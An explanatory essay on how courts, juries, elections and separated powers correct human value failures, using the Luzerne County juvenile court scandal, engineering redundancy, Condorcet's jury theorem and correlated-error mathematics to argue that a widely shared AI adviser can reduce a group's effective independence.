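# Institutions as Error Correction for Human Value Failures, and What Shared AI Does to Them

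## What it means for an institution to correct people's failings

Courts, elections, juries, legislatures and expert committees have several people decide under rules, rather than one person alone. Their defenders often argue that fallible people are safer deciding together, because one member can object to another's error. Engineers defend spare engines and backup computers on similar grounds. The comparison holds better for some kinds of error than for others, and it is weaker when the people who ought to catch an error are prone to the same one. That is more likely if they have all put the question to the same AI system.

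In the mid-2000s, Mark Ciavarella was a juvenile court judge in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania. The Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice (2010), which later investigated his court, reported that he automatically sent every student arrested for fighting at school to a placement outside the home, regardless of how serious the fight was. Federal prosecutors charged Ciavarella and a fellow judge with taking payoffs from the operators of two juvenile detention centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Commission calls for overhaul of juvenile courts* (2010) put the payoffs at more than $2.8 million. Both judges went to prison.

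Several people could have protected the child from that rule. A defence lawyer could have objected, a prosecutor could have reported the judge, and a higher court could have reversed him. The legislature could have changed the law he applied, and voters, who elect Pennsylvania's trial judges, could have removed him. A jury could not have helped, since Pennsylvania tries juveniles without one. Very little of this happened in time. The Butler Eagle, a Pennsylvania newspaper, reported that 54 per cent of the children in the cases Ciavarella heard between 2003 and 2008 had no lawyer. A child without a lawyer is unlikely to appeal. Jacqueline Musto Carroll, who had been first assistant to the county's chief prosecutor, told the commission that she had not known how many children lacked one. The commission's chairman, John Cleland, said that nobody had come forward to challenge or report the judges.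 WHYY's *Report offers scathing critique of Pa. "cash for kids" scandal* says he named defence attorneys, prosecutors, police and probation officers as people who might have done so.

The Juvenile Law Center, a Philadelphia advocacy group, made the objection that finally worked. State Senator Baker thought the county's own figures should have alerted people long before, but added that "Numbers do not self-indict." In October 2009 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court vacated Ciavarella's findings of delinquency from 2003 to May 2008. He had presided over more than 6,500 cases, according to the Juvenile Law Center's *Lessons From Luzerne County Report* (2018). The court had the power to reverse him the whole time, but didn't use it until some six years after the earliest cases.

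### Mistakes of fact and failures of value

A value failure occurs when a person acts on values that are corrupted, biased, short-sighted or badly applied to a new situation. A judge who convicts the wrong boy over a school fight has made a mistake about facts. Another judge might have the right boy and know that he only shoved someone in a corridor, but still send him away for months. If the judge does this because he is tired, dislikes boys of that sort, or has a stake in keeping a detention center full, it is a value failure. Better evidence about the fight would correct the first judge's error but not the second's.

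The distinction also affects what researchers can measure. In *Securities Against Misrule*, a study of juries, assemblies and elections, Jon Elster points out that judging an institution by its outcomes requires some agreement on what a good outcome is, and philosophers have given many rival answers. This difficulty goes away when the good outcome is the factual truth, as in a jury's verdict. Researchers can therefore often check whether a group got a fact right, but they have no comparable way to check whether it was just. A committee's good record on factual questions would not show whether it was cruel or short-sighted.

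### Unsafe people, and the usual reply

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, suggested that many AI safety problems are likely to have counterparts in humans. Issawiki's entry *Human safety problem* gives the example of a cleaning robot that learned its job in a factory and behaves dangerously in an office. Engineers call it distributional shift when a system meets conditions unlike those it learned from. People's values also come from a limited range of experience, and Dai worried that outside that range they may give almost random answers. New technology could offer temptations that nobody has practice in resisting, or give people power faster than their moral judgement can adapt. Other people, or AI systems, could deliberately search for arguments that are wrong but persuasive. The old observation that power corrupts fits the same pattern. Dai concluded that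 AI designers should not start by assuming that the humans their systems serve are safe.

The idea has developed little since then. In April 2026, the Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* topic page was still a stub with seven posts, four of them by Dai.

A natural reply is that societies have never depended on safe individuals, because they divide power. *Resilience via fragmented power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this idea to AI, arguing that even a malevolent AI is not a problem if it has little power. The reply works well against a lone tyrant or an erratic judge, since a committee will usually be less erratic than a randomly chosen member. It is much weaker against a failing that the members share. If a new situation confuses everyone's values in the same direction, a vote will reproduce that confusion. Formally dividing power is also not always enough, since Luzerne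 County had divided power, at least on paper.

### Ensembles, redundancy and cross-checks

Engineers have been building reliable systems out of unreliable parts for about seventy years. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces this work to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s was trying to build dependable computers from thousands of undependable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave. This is an ensemble, in which several judges or models answer separately and a vote or an average combines their answers.

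Juries and elections are the obvious institutional ensembles. How much they gain from combining votes depends on the members' competence (the probability that a single member gives the right answer) and on how independently the members err. Some political philosophers use these gains to defend epistemic democracy, the view that democratic procedures are justified partly because they tend to reach good decisions.

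Unlike vacuum tubes, people have interests and talk to each other. A voter knows that one vote almost never decides an election and may sensibly choose to stay uninformed, which economists call rational ignorance. Discussion among jurors can correct one member's error or spread it to the other eleven. Elster mentions that juries apparently often begin with a secret straw ballot. This collects some separate opinions before the discussion starts.

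Redundancy means keeping spare components that do the same job, so that the whole still works if one fails. In Downer's example, a part has a 0.0001 probability of failing over some period. If two such parts fail independently, the probability that both fail is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in a hundred million. In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau applied the idea to government agencies. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system", whereas administrators tend to treat any duplication between offices as waste. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), a blog post that applies Landau to military purchasing, calculates that a perfectly streamlined process with a hundred steps, each 99 per cent reliable and none with a backup, succeeds only 36.6 per cent of the time.

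Duplication can also expose an error that a single office would never notice in itself. The same post gives the example of the US Defense Department, which was paying over $400 million for an average satellite launch and had no way of knowing that this was too much until a second supplier, SpaceX, offered launches for under $100 million. But duplicating people has a weakness that duplicating aircraft engines does not. Downer reports a warning from the political scientist Scott Sagan about "social shirking", in which each of two people responsible for a task assumes that the other will take up the slack.

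In a cross-check, one body examines another's decision and can block or reverse it. Appeal courts, executive vetoes and second chambers can all serve this purpose. Law & Liberty's *How Separation-of-Power Systems Can Disrupt, Rather than Preserve, the Status Quo* notes that second chambers in some countries can only stop or delay a bill. The American constitution mixes cross-checks with overlap. According to a 2026 post on the legal blog Balkinization, its framers gave up strict separation and let each branch take on some of the others' powers.

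A cross-check catches only the failings that the checker is willing to examine. Elster cites *Tanner v. United States*, in which jurors had drunk heavily during a trial. The Supreme Court declined to overturn the verdict on that ground, reasoning that alcohol was no more an "outside influence" on a juror than a virus or a lack of sleep. This check would therefore also miss an exhausted jury. Cross-checking also leads to a regress. Downer observes that the device that monitors redundant parts cannot itself have endless backups, so some component just has to work. In a legal system, that component is the highest court.

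People in institutions also help choose who will check them. Presidents nominate judges, and party leaders promote the legislators who are supposed to hold them to account. Unlike a backup generator, people who serve as a check can also decide to give up that role. Sunstein (2026) recalls the New York Times headlines of March 1933 on Germany's Enabling Act, which transferred the legislature's powers to Hitler's government.

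### When the safeguards fail together

On 24 June 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747, which could fly relatively safely on one engine, lost all four over the Indian Ocean. Aviation engineers had thought a quadruple failure so improbable that airlines taught pilots to read any sign of it as a faulty instrument. The aircraft had flown into volcanic ash, which affected every engine, so the extra engines gave no protection. The engines restarted once the aircraft had sunk below the ash cloud.

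This was a common-mode failure, in which components that seem separate fail together from one cause. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls this common-cause failure, and told reactor operators in 1999 that it can be a major cause of breakdown in highly redundant systems. This is because each added spare makes it less likely that all the parts will fail independently, but doesn't protect against a cause that affects all of them. Downer's other examples include the Ariane 5 rocket, whose guidance computer encountered a number too large for it to handle and handed over to an identical backup, which shut down milliseconds later for the same reason.

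Downer's case of a three-engined Lockheed airliner is probably the closest parallel to an institution. Its engines were sound and physically separate, but the same maintenance staff had serviced all three and left the same oil seals out of each. In Luzerne County, the people who might have objected also had a good deal in common. The commission found that one assistant prosecutor had started in Ciavarella's courtroom without knowing how juvenile courts worked elsewhere. A lawyer in that position would take the judge's practice to be normal.

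Error correlation measures how far two judges' errors move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective number is how many fully independent judges a group of partly correlated judges is worth. For a jury of twelve who have all absorbed the same prejudice, it may be far below twelve. AI can raise error correlation through algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. If a trial judge, the defence lawyer and the appeal judge's clerk all consult one chatbot that tends to recommend severity for a certain kind of defendant, that bias could influence all three, and each would take the others' agreement as confirmation.

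The standard engineering remedy is diversity. For example, an airline must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine before it may fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans. Downer concludes that such measures help, but less than full independence would.

### Changing people or limiting them

An institution may constrain people, which limits what they can do but leaves their values alone, or it may achieve value correction, which changes what they value. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court constrained Ciavarella when it threw out his rulings, but this did not make him kinder. The results of constraint and value correction can look the same from outside for as long as the institution lasts.

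Most of the devices in Elster's book are constraints. Courts keep a defendant's criminal record from jurors, so a prejudiced juror has less information to be prejudiced by. A secret ballot doesn't make voters less greedy, but it stops a vote buyer from checking that he got the vote he paid for. Rotation removes officials before their posts can corrupt them. John Lilburne defended it to the soldiers of Cromwell's army on the grounds that "standing water though never so pure at first, in time putrifies", though Elster adds that rotation can also make an institution less competent. Even incentives, which Elster classes as acting on motives, mostly change which actions benefit a person and need not change what the person cares about.

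Whether living under courts and elections for a long time eventually changes people's values is a question for history and attitude studies. The answer matters because if institutions only constrain people, Dai's unsafe humans remain unsafe and will act that way when somebody removes the constraint.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematicians can prove how accurate a majority will be, given the members' competence and the correlation between their errors. Whether actual jurors or voters have those properties is an empirical question. Constitutional writers explain what a check is for, and historians can find cases where it worked or failed, but they usually have no similar country without the check for comparison. Experimenters can make such comparisons by giving the same problem to individuals and groups, or the same specification to several programming teams, and counting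 the errors, though the problems nearly always have factual answers. Field tests of peer review use real reviewers and real papers, but agreement among reviewers is much easier to measure than the merit of a paper.

Court records are plentiful but hard to interpret. A reversal on appeal shows that two courts disagreed, but not which of them was right. Attitude studies bear most directly on whether institutions change values, but people with certain values also tend to build certain institutions, so researchers need some accident of history to tell cause from effect. Official inquiries can reconstruct a failure in detail, including who knew what. However, governments set them up after disasters, not after a colleague quietly talks a judge out of a bad rule, so they are a poor guide to how often checks succeed. Members of an inquiry may also have ties to the institutions they investigate. Pennsylvania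 Courts' *Interbranch Commission on Juvenile Justice* records that the chief justice, the governor and legislative leaders chose all eleven members of the Luzerne commission, which examined a failure in the state's own courts.

Shared errors are easier to measure in AI models than in people. Researchers can put thousands of identical questions to dozens of models and calculate how much their errors overlap, whereas no panel of judges would answer that many. Measuring how much of a shared error passes into human decisions requires a further experiment with human subjects. Auditors who pose as voters can learn what advice a chatbot gives, but not how people vote after reading it. Surveys can count only the judges and officials who admit to using AI, and incident reports cover only the errors that somebody caught.

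## Mathematical theory: when a group is more reliable than its members

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a majority vote would be right. He imagined a group choosing between two options, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the members err independently, so one member's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. On these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, provided both have an odd number of members, which prevents ties. As the group grows, its probability of being right approaches 1.

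Reliability rises quickly with group size. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of three is right 78.4 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of nine is right 90.1 per cent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that 100,000 voters who are each right only 51 per cent of the time would produce a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

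This happens because extra members correct more errors than they introduce. If two judges join a single judge, and all three have a competence of 0.7, the new judges change the outcome only if they both disagree with her. The probability that she is wrong and they are both right is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. The probability that she is right and they are both wrong is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. The difference, 0.084, accounts for the whole rise from 70 to 78.4 per cent. In a bigger group, two extra members can change the outcome only when the existing majority is a single vote, but they are still more likely to correct an error than to introduce one. The group's accuracy approaches certainty as it grows for a simpler reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. Over many tosses, the share of correct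 ones settles near 0.7, which is a majority.

Below one half, everything runs in reverse. Nine members with a competence of 0.3 reach the right answer 9.9 per cent of the time, and a very large group of them almost never does. So the theorem is not a general reason to trust majorities, because voting amplifies whatever tendency the members already have. If the judges of a court share a prejudice that makes each of them more often wrong than right about some kind of defendant, enlarging the court makes its rulings worse. (This supposes that there is a right answer about how to treat the defendant, which philosophers dispute for moral questions.)

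Unequal competence is also a problem, because a majority can be less reliable than its best member. If one judge on a panel is right 90 per cent of the time and the other two are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 79.2 per cent of the time. The philosopher David Estlund rejects the conclusion that experts should therefore rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, he argues that nobody can identify the experts beyond reasonable doubt, and that the people they shut out could rightly object.

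### What correlation costs

Independence is the assumption that does most of the work, and it is also the least realistic. Its importance is easiest to calculate for judges who each estimate a number, such as the damages owed to an injured worker, and then take the average. Suppose there are n judges, the error of each has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it scatters), and any two errors have correlation ρ. To get the variance of the average error, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances between different judges, then divide by n²:

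(nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The part with n in it shrinks as the group grows, but σ²ρ never does. A group of m independent judges would have an average error with variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, ten judges are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. Adding more judges can never raise this above 5, because the formula cannot exceed 1/ρ. Halving the correlation to 0.1 would raise that limit to 10, which no number of judges with a correlation of 0.2 could reach.

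Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, similarly found that when any decision-maker consults several dependent sources, those sources are together equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each added source can fall very rapidly. The same formula has recently become a standard way to assess panels of AI models, and Kohli (2026) used it to calculate the two effective votes in the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

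Machine-learning researchers came at the problem from a different direction. In the 1990s many of them were averaging the outputs of several neural networks, and Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed exactly how much this helps. Take the squared error of each member's answer, and average these over the members. Then measure how far the members disagree, by averaging the squared distance of each answer from the group's answer. Krogh and Vedelsby call this disagreement the ambiguity. For every question,

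squared error of the group = average squared error of the members − ambiguity

Suppose the true value is 100 and two members guess 90 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The group's answer is 105, and each guess is 15 away from it, so the ambiguity is 225. The group's squared error is 250 − 225 = 25, which matches an answer that is off by 5. If the members guess 110 and 130 instead, their squared errors average 500, the ambiguity is only 100, and the group is off by 20. Both guesses are too high, so averaging reduces their error only a little, and the member who guessed 110 would have done better alone. The equation guarantees that a group does at least as well as its average member, but its best member may still be more accurate.

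This decomposition is an algebraic identity, so it holds however the errors arise, even if they are not independent. Because the group's squared error cannot be negative, the members' average squared error must be at least as large as their disagreement. So when members disagree widely, an outsider who doesn't know the truth can still tell that some of them are badly wrong. An outsider can learn much less from agreement, because members agree both when they are all right and when they have all made the same mistake.

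Krogh and Vedelsby concluded, "We want the networks to disagree!" But making members disagree may also make them individually worse. In one experiment, they withheld a different 40 of 200 training examples from each of five networks, so each learned from different but less data. The ensemble did about as well as when every network saw all 200, but no better. Under other conditions, withholding examples could either help or hurt.

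### Nine members and one adviser

The same trade-off appears when members of a group start to consult a common adviser. If nine members vote independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 90.1 per cent of the time. Three of the members then begin to copy an adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time.

When the adviser is right, the group already has three correct votes and needs two more from the six remaining members, which it gets with probability 0.989. When the adviser is wrong, the group needs five correct votes from those six, which it gets with probability 0.420. Overall, the group is right with probability 0.8 × 0.989 + 0.2 × 0.420 = 0.875, which is lower than before anyone took advice. Repeating the calculation for other numbers of copiers gives the following.

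| Members who copy the adviser | Average competence of the nine | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 90.1% |
| 1 | 71.1% | 91.5% |
| 2 | 72.2% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 74.4% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| 9 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Once five members copy the adviser, it controls a majority and the other members' votes make no difference. The group has become less accurate even though each copier has become more accurate, and no individual would have reason to notice. When a fourth member starts copying, her own accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, and she would be right to think that her judgement had improved, but the group's accuracy falls from 87.5 to 83.2 per cent. The group does best when exactly one member copies the adviser, so the loss comes from counting the adviser's opinion more than once, not from the adviser itself.

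A good enough adviser can make a group more reliable even if every member copies it. Nine members who all copy the adviser will outperform nine who think for themselves if the adviser is right more than 90.1 per cent of the time. If only three copy it, the adviser needs to be right just over 84.6 per cent of the time to be an improvement. A shared source is therefore not always a danger, but it should be compared with the independent group rather than, as is usual, with the individual who consults it. Some independence is worth keeping even when the adviser is better than the group. If the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, the group is right 95 per cent of the time when everyone copies it, but 96.1 per cent when only three do.

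People sometimes follow advice. Voting theorists have long modelled this with an "opinion leader" model, in which each member adopts the leader's answer with probability π and otherwise decides alone. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) translated this model into correlations between votes. If the leader is as competent as the members, any two votes have a correlation of π². Members who follow the leader half the time therefore have a correlation of 0.25, and nine of them are equivalent to three independent members. If the leader is instead correct with probability q, and the members' votes end up correct with probability μ, the correlation is π²q(1 − q) / [μ(1 − μ)].

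If members follow the leader rarely enough, most of a large crowd will be right even when the leader is wrong. For two options and members with a competence of 0.7, Karge's condition is π < 2/7, which means following the leader less than about 29 per cent of the time. The threshold is 2/7 because a member who follows the leader that often votes correctly with probability 5/7 × 0.7 = 0.5 when the leader is wrong. If members follow more often, the crowd goes wrong whenever the leader does, however large it is.

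Because of that threshold, the effective number can understate how reliable a large crowd is. Suppose that members follow an equally competent leader 20 per cent of the time. The correlation is 0.04, so by the formula no crowd is worth more than 25 independent voters. But in a very large crowd, the share of correct votes will be 76 per cent when the leader is right and 56 per cent when the leader is wrong. Both are majorities, so the crowd is practically always right. The formula measures how much the average error varies, while the result of a majority vote depends only on whether the share of correct votes exceeds one half. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) likewise warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number they use does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

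They also point out that the pattern of shared errors matters as well as the amount. The measured correlation goes up when most judges fail on the same cases, but it can fall when the errors are concentrated in a smaller group, even while majority decisions are becoming less reliable. The nine-member example with three copiers has seven separate opinions. The standard formula, applied to the average correlation, gives an effective number of 5.4. An alternative that Kohli uses as a check divides the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix (roughly, the strength of the strongest pattern of shared error) and gives 3. Both figures are correct, but they summarize different things. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of cases with trusted answers to find out which judges err together before choosing a voting rule, though an institution that decides questions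 of value will rarely have such a set.

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) studies a decision-maker who knows how good each source is but not how their errors are related. It looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed result under the worst possible correlation. When there are two possible actions and two possible states of the world, one such strategy is to follow a single source and ignore the others. This standard is extremely cautious, and few people would use it to run a court, but it means that a second opinion has no guaranteed value unless the decision-maker knows something about where it came from.

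### Common causes and the ceiling they set

A secret ballot, or a rule against discussing the case, stops members from influencing each other but doesn't make their votes independent, because common causes can still correlate them. Dietrich and Spiekermann credit the political scientist Krishna Ladha with one of the most systematic treatments of the subject. In papers published between 1992 and 1995, Ladha showed that shared information typically correlates jurors' votes even if the jurors never speak to one another. He also proved versions of Condorcet's theorem that hold when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation stays within limits.

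*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extended this kind of result to a wide class of voting rules. A large society will still converge on the right answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows. This condition seems reasonable for people who are influenced mainly by their neighbours, because most pairs of voters in a big country are not neighbours. It does not fit people who all watch one television channel or ask one chatbot, because adding more of them does not reduce the average covariance.

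Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. Even if the economists don't communicate, they read the same published accounts, in which the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. The same weather might even give them all headaches. So if one economist is wrong, the others probably are too.

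Once an observer holds all these common causes fixed, the remaining errors are independent, but the assumption that members are competent may no longer hold. Economists may be right about most recessions, but given the evidence and theories they had, their chance of being right about this one was no better than half. This makes Condorcet's theorem hard to apply, because members' errors are independent only when a particular problem is considered, while their competence may hold only as an average over all problems.

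Dietrich and Spiekermann use an artificial example to show how much damage this can do. Half of all problems are easy, and each member has a 0.99 probability of getting them right. The other half are difficult, and that probability falls to 0.49. A single member is right 74 per cent of the time. A very large group gets practically all of the easy problems right, but it gets practically all of the difficult ones wrong because each member is slightly more likely to be wrong than right on them. The group is therefore right only 50 per cent of the time.

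They then prove a more modest theorem. Suppose that members are more often competent than incompetent, in the sense that a competence of 0.6 is at least as common as one of 0.4, and likewise for every other pair equally far above and below 0.5. (The artificial case breaks this rule, because 0.49 occurs and 0.51 never does.) Larger groups are then at least as accurate as smaller ones, but they don't approach certainty. Their accuracy converges to the share of problems that are easy, plus half the share that are exactly on the borderline. If 80 per cent of problems are easy and the rest are difficult, accuracy approaches but does not exceed 80 per cent as the group grows.

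This is probably the most useful of the jury theorems for thinking about value failures. An unfamiliar situation of the kind that worried Wei Dai can be, in the theorem's terms, a difficult problem for everyone at once. A larger parliament would face the same ceiling as a smaller one, and only making the problem easier could raise it. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that education and discussion can do this. Discussion looks dangerous in Condorcet's original version because it gives people common sources, but in theirs it can turn a difficult problem into an easy one by spreading a piece of evidence that only one member had. It can also spread misleading evidence, and the theorem can't be used to predict which will happen.

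### Members who vote strategically, or not at all

So far, every member has voted for what he or she believes. In the 1990s economists noticed that this may not be rational, even when all the members want only a correct decision. A single vote matters only when the others are evenly split. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a juror on a panel of nine who thinks the defendant is guilty. If her vote is decisive, four of her colleagues must think he is innocent. That gives her a reason to doubt her own view, so she votes to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they acquit a man they all believe is guilty. But the reasoning only makes sense if the other eight vote sincerely, so it fails when everyone follows it.

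In 1998 the economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied the idea to juries that must be unanimous to convict. Under this rule, a juror's vote is decisive only if the other eleven have all voted guilty. A juror with private doubts may conclude that so many people can hardly be wrong, and vote guilty too. Suppose that each juror's private impression is right 70 per cent of the time, that guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and that jurors want to convict only if they are 90 per cent sure. If all twelve voted on their private impressions, they would convict about one innocent defendant in two million. In the model's equilibrium, doubtful jurors vote guilty nearly half the time, and the jury convicts about one innocent defendant in 200. Adding jurors hardly changes this, so unanimity protects the innocent much less than multiplying the jurors' individual error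 rates would suggest. The strategic jury also convicts more of the guilty, 13.5 per cent instead of 1.4, so the jurors are partly compensating for a rule that would otherwise convict almost no one.

This model may not describe actual jurors well. Many people would find the calculation bizarre. Jurors also talk before they vote, which lets them pool their impressions openly. And someone who cares even slightly about voting honestly has little reason to vote strategically in a large group, where the chance of being decisive is tiny. The model may be most useful as a warning that the rule for combining votes can change how people vote, which doesn't happen with von Neumann's identical machines.

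Similar reasoning can lead a member to abstain. A poorly informed voter whose vote decides the outcome may be cancelling the vote of a better informed one, which economists call the swing voter's curse. In the model in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, voters who know too little respond by abstaining, and the resulting turnout is optimal even though the group loses whatever the non-voters knew.

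That assumes people know how reliable they are. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026), members have to learn this from a series of practice problems, finding out after each one whether their answer was right. They don't get better at the task, but they update an estimate of their own competence. In the final round, they vote only if they are sufficiently confident that their competence exceeds one half. Karge proves that, as the group grows, its chance of being right still approaches certainty, provided that its average competence stays above one half and the bar for voting isn't set impossibly high.

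He also simulated groups in which half the members had a competence of 0.35 and the other half 0.75. After 19 practice problems, with the bar at 50 per cent confidence, about 9 per cent of the weak members voted and 99 per cent of the strong ones did. These groups did better than groups in which everybody voted. But when Karge raised the bar too far, strong members also stopped voting and performance dropped.

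Abstention of this kind would be an easy improvement for many committees, but it requires feedback on past votes and a final question that resembles the practice ones, and these are often missing. Telling members when they were wrong is feasible for weather forecasts but much harder for criminal sentences or budgets. If the final question is unfamiliar, a member with an excellent record on familiar cases will still vote with full confidence. Karge's theorem also still assumes that members err independently, but members who share a misleading source would all pass the test together.

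### Does diversity beat ability?

Another argument for groups is based on problem-solving rather than voting. In 2004 Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem under which a randomly chosen group can outperform a group of the best individual problem-solvers. Defenders of democracy, notably the political theorist Hélène Landemore, have used the theorem to argue that a diverse assembly may be wiser than a committee of experts.

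For example, suppose a problem has three possible solutions, worth 50, 80 and 100 points. Ann can get from the 50-point solution to the 100-point one, but at 80 she sees no way to improve. Bob can get from 80 to 100, but gets stuck at 50. From a random starting point, Ann scores 93.3 on average and Bob 83.3. Two people who think exactly like Ann still average 93.3, since they get stuck in the same place, but Ann and Bob together always reach 100.

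Hong and Page's general version has many searchers, none of whom ever makes a solution worse. They assume that one type of searcher is the best on average, that even this type sometimes gets stuck, and that wherever anyone gets stuck short of the best solution, some other type can make progress. In a very large population drawn at random, the top performers will be mostly copies of the single best type, so a team of them is hardly better than one of them. A random team of the same size, if large enough, will contain the types needed to make progress wherever others get stuck. Hong and Page also ran computer simulations in which searchers looked for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle, and random teams again beat teams of the top performers.

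Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis, criticized both the theorem and the simulations in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. She found a gap in the theorem as originally stated, which an extra assumption can repair. Her more damaging objection was that the repaired theorem is close to trivial. Its premises guarantee that the random team always reaches the best solution and that the best individual sometimes doesn't, and the team of experts is in effect made up of copies of that individual. She also argued that the simulations demonstrated the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew, and had nothing to do with diversity among people.

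The philosopher Daniel Singer replied to the last point in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019). He reran the simulations with teams chosen to be as diverse as possible. These did better than random teams, so randomness could not be the explanation. But the same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and their colleagues found that the result depends heavily on the kind of problem. With Hong and Page's random values, a method that works well on one problem is no more likely than another to work on the next, so expertise doesn't really exist. When the researchers made neighbouring values resemble each other, skill began to carry over between problems, and teams of the best individuals could come out ahead.

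Thompson seems to be right that the theorem itself proves very little about assemblies. It assumes that someone in the group can always find an improvement, which fails in a society whose members share a blind spot. The simulations are better evidence, but they support a narrower claim, that variety helps most on problems where nobody's past success is much of a guide. Hong and Page also assume that all searchers score solutions identically, so when one finds a better solution, the others recognise it at once and adopt it. This assumption matters a good deal for value failures, because members of a real assembly may understand a better proposal and still prefer one that benefits them.

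## Constitutional theory and record: separated powers as checks on each other

### Madison's mechanism

Because separated powers check one another, a single sound body may be enough to stop a bad decision, whereas a majority vote goes wrong when most voters are wrong.

The classic statement of how separated powers check each other is Montesquieu's *Of the Laws Which Establish Political Liberty, with Regard to the Constitution*, Book XI of *The Spirit of Laws* (1748). Montesquieu thought that everyone who holds power is apt to abuse it and that even virtue needs limits, so "power should be a check to power". He distinguished the power of resolving, which is the power to make or amend a decision, from the power of rejecting, which is the power to annul someone else's. In the English constitution as he described it, each house of the legislature could reject the other's bills, and the king could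 reject their bills but could not make laws himself. Montesquieu admitted that such a system would naturally come to a standstill, but he expected events to force the king and both houses to move together.

James Madison borrowed the idea to defend the proposed American constitution against critics who complained that it mixed the legislative, executive and judicial powers. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison (1788) replied that Montesquieu had never asked for complete separation, since the English king both vetoed bills and appointed judges. The danger, he argued, came when the same people held all of one power and all of another. Some mixing is necessary, because a president with no part in lawmaking could not block a law.

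A week later, Madison (1788) explained in *The Federalist 51* what would make officeholders use these powers. They need both the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do so, which the design supplies by tying each person's interests to the rights of the office. A senator who cares only about his own importance will still object when a president bypasses the Senate, because that makes senators less important. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," Madison wrote. He called this making up for "the defect of better motives", so he was proposing to constrain officeholders rather than correct their values.

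Madison saw some good in people. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the founders' ideas, points out that *The Federalist* also credits human nature with qualities that deserve esteem. Madison regarded voters as the main control on government and the checks between branches as "auxiliary precautions". He also allowed exceptions to his rules. Ideally, no branch would have a say in choosing another's members, but judges need special qualifications, so he accepted that the other branches would appoint them. He expected that, with life tenure, judges would soon stop feeling indebted to those who had appointed them.

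### What blocking costs

Suppose two legislative chambers each pass 90 per cent of good measures and 20 per cent of bad ones, and a measure needs the approval of both. If they judge independently, 81 per cent of good measures (0.9 × 0.9) and 4 per cent of bad ones (0.2 × 0.2) pass both chambers. If they always agree, the second chamber makes no difference, and the figures remain 90 and 20 per cent. With an error correlation of 0.5, the results are halfway between, at 85.5 and 12 per cent.

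Other rules give different results, even with equally competent and fully independent bodies.

| Rule | Good measures that pass | Bad measures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 20% |
| Two bodies, both must approve | 81% | 4% |
| Two bodies, either can approve | 99% | 36% |
| Three bodies, majority decides | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Three bodies, all must approve | 72.9% | 0.8% |

Majority voting among three bodies reduces two kinds of error: passing bad measures and blocking good ones. Requiring all three to approve reduces the first but increases the second, so it seems the worse method unless some of the bodies are corrupted. If two of the three pass whatever a corrupt leader wants, a majority vote passes all of it, but a unanimity rule still stops 80 per cent of bad measures. This protection lasts as long as one body remains honest. It doesn't help against a corrupt body that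 blocks everything, because unanimity lets that body stop every good measure, whereas under majority voting the other two can outvote it.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) worked out the general trade-off for evaluators who accept or reject projects and sometimes misjudge them. In what they call a hierarchy, a project must pass both of two evaluators. In a polyarchy, a project that one evaluator rejects gets a second chance with the other. If the evaluators are equally good in both systems, the polyarchy always accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

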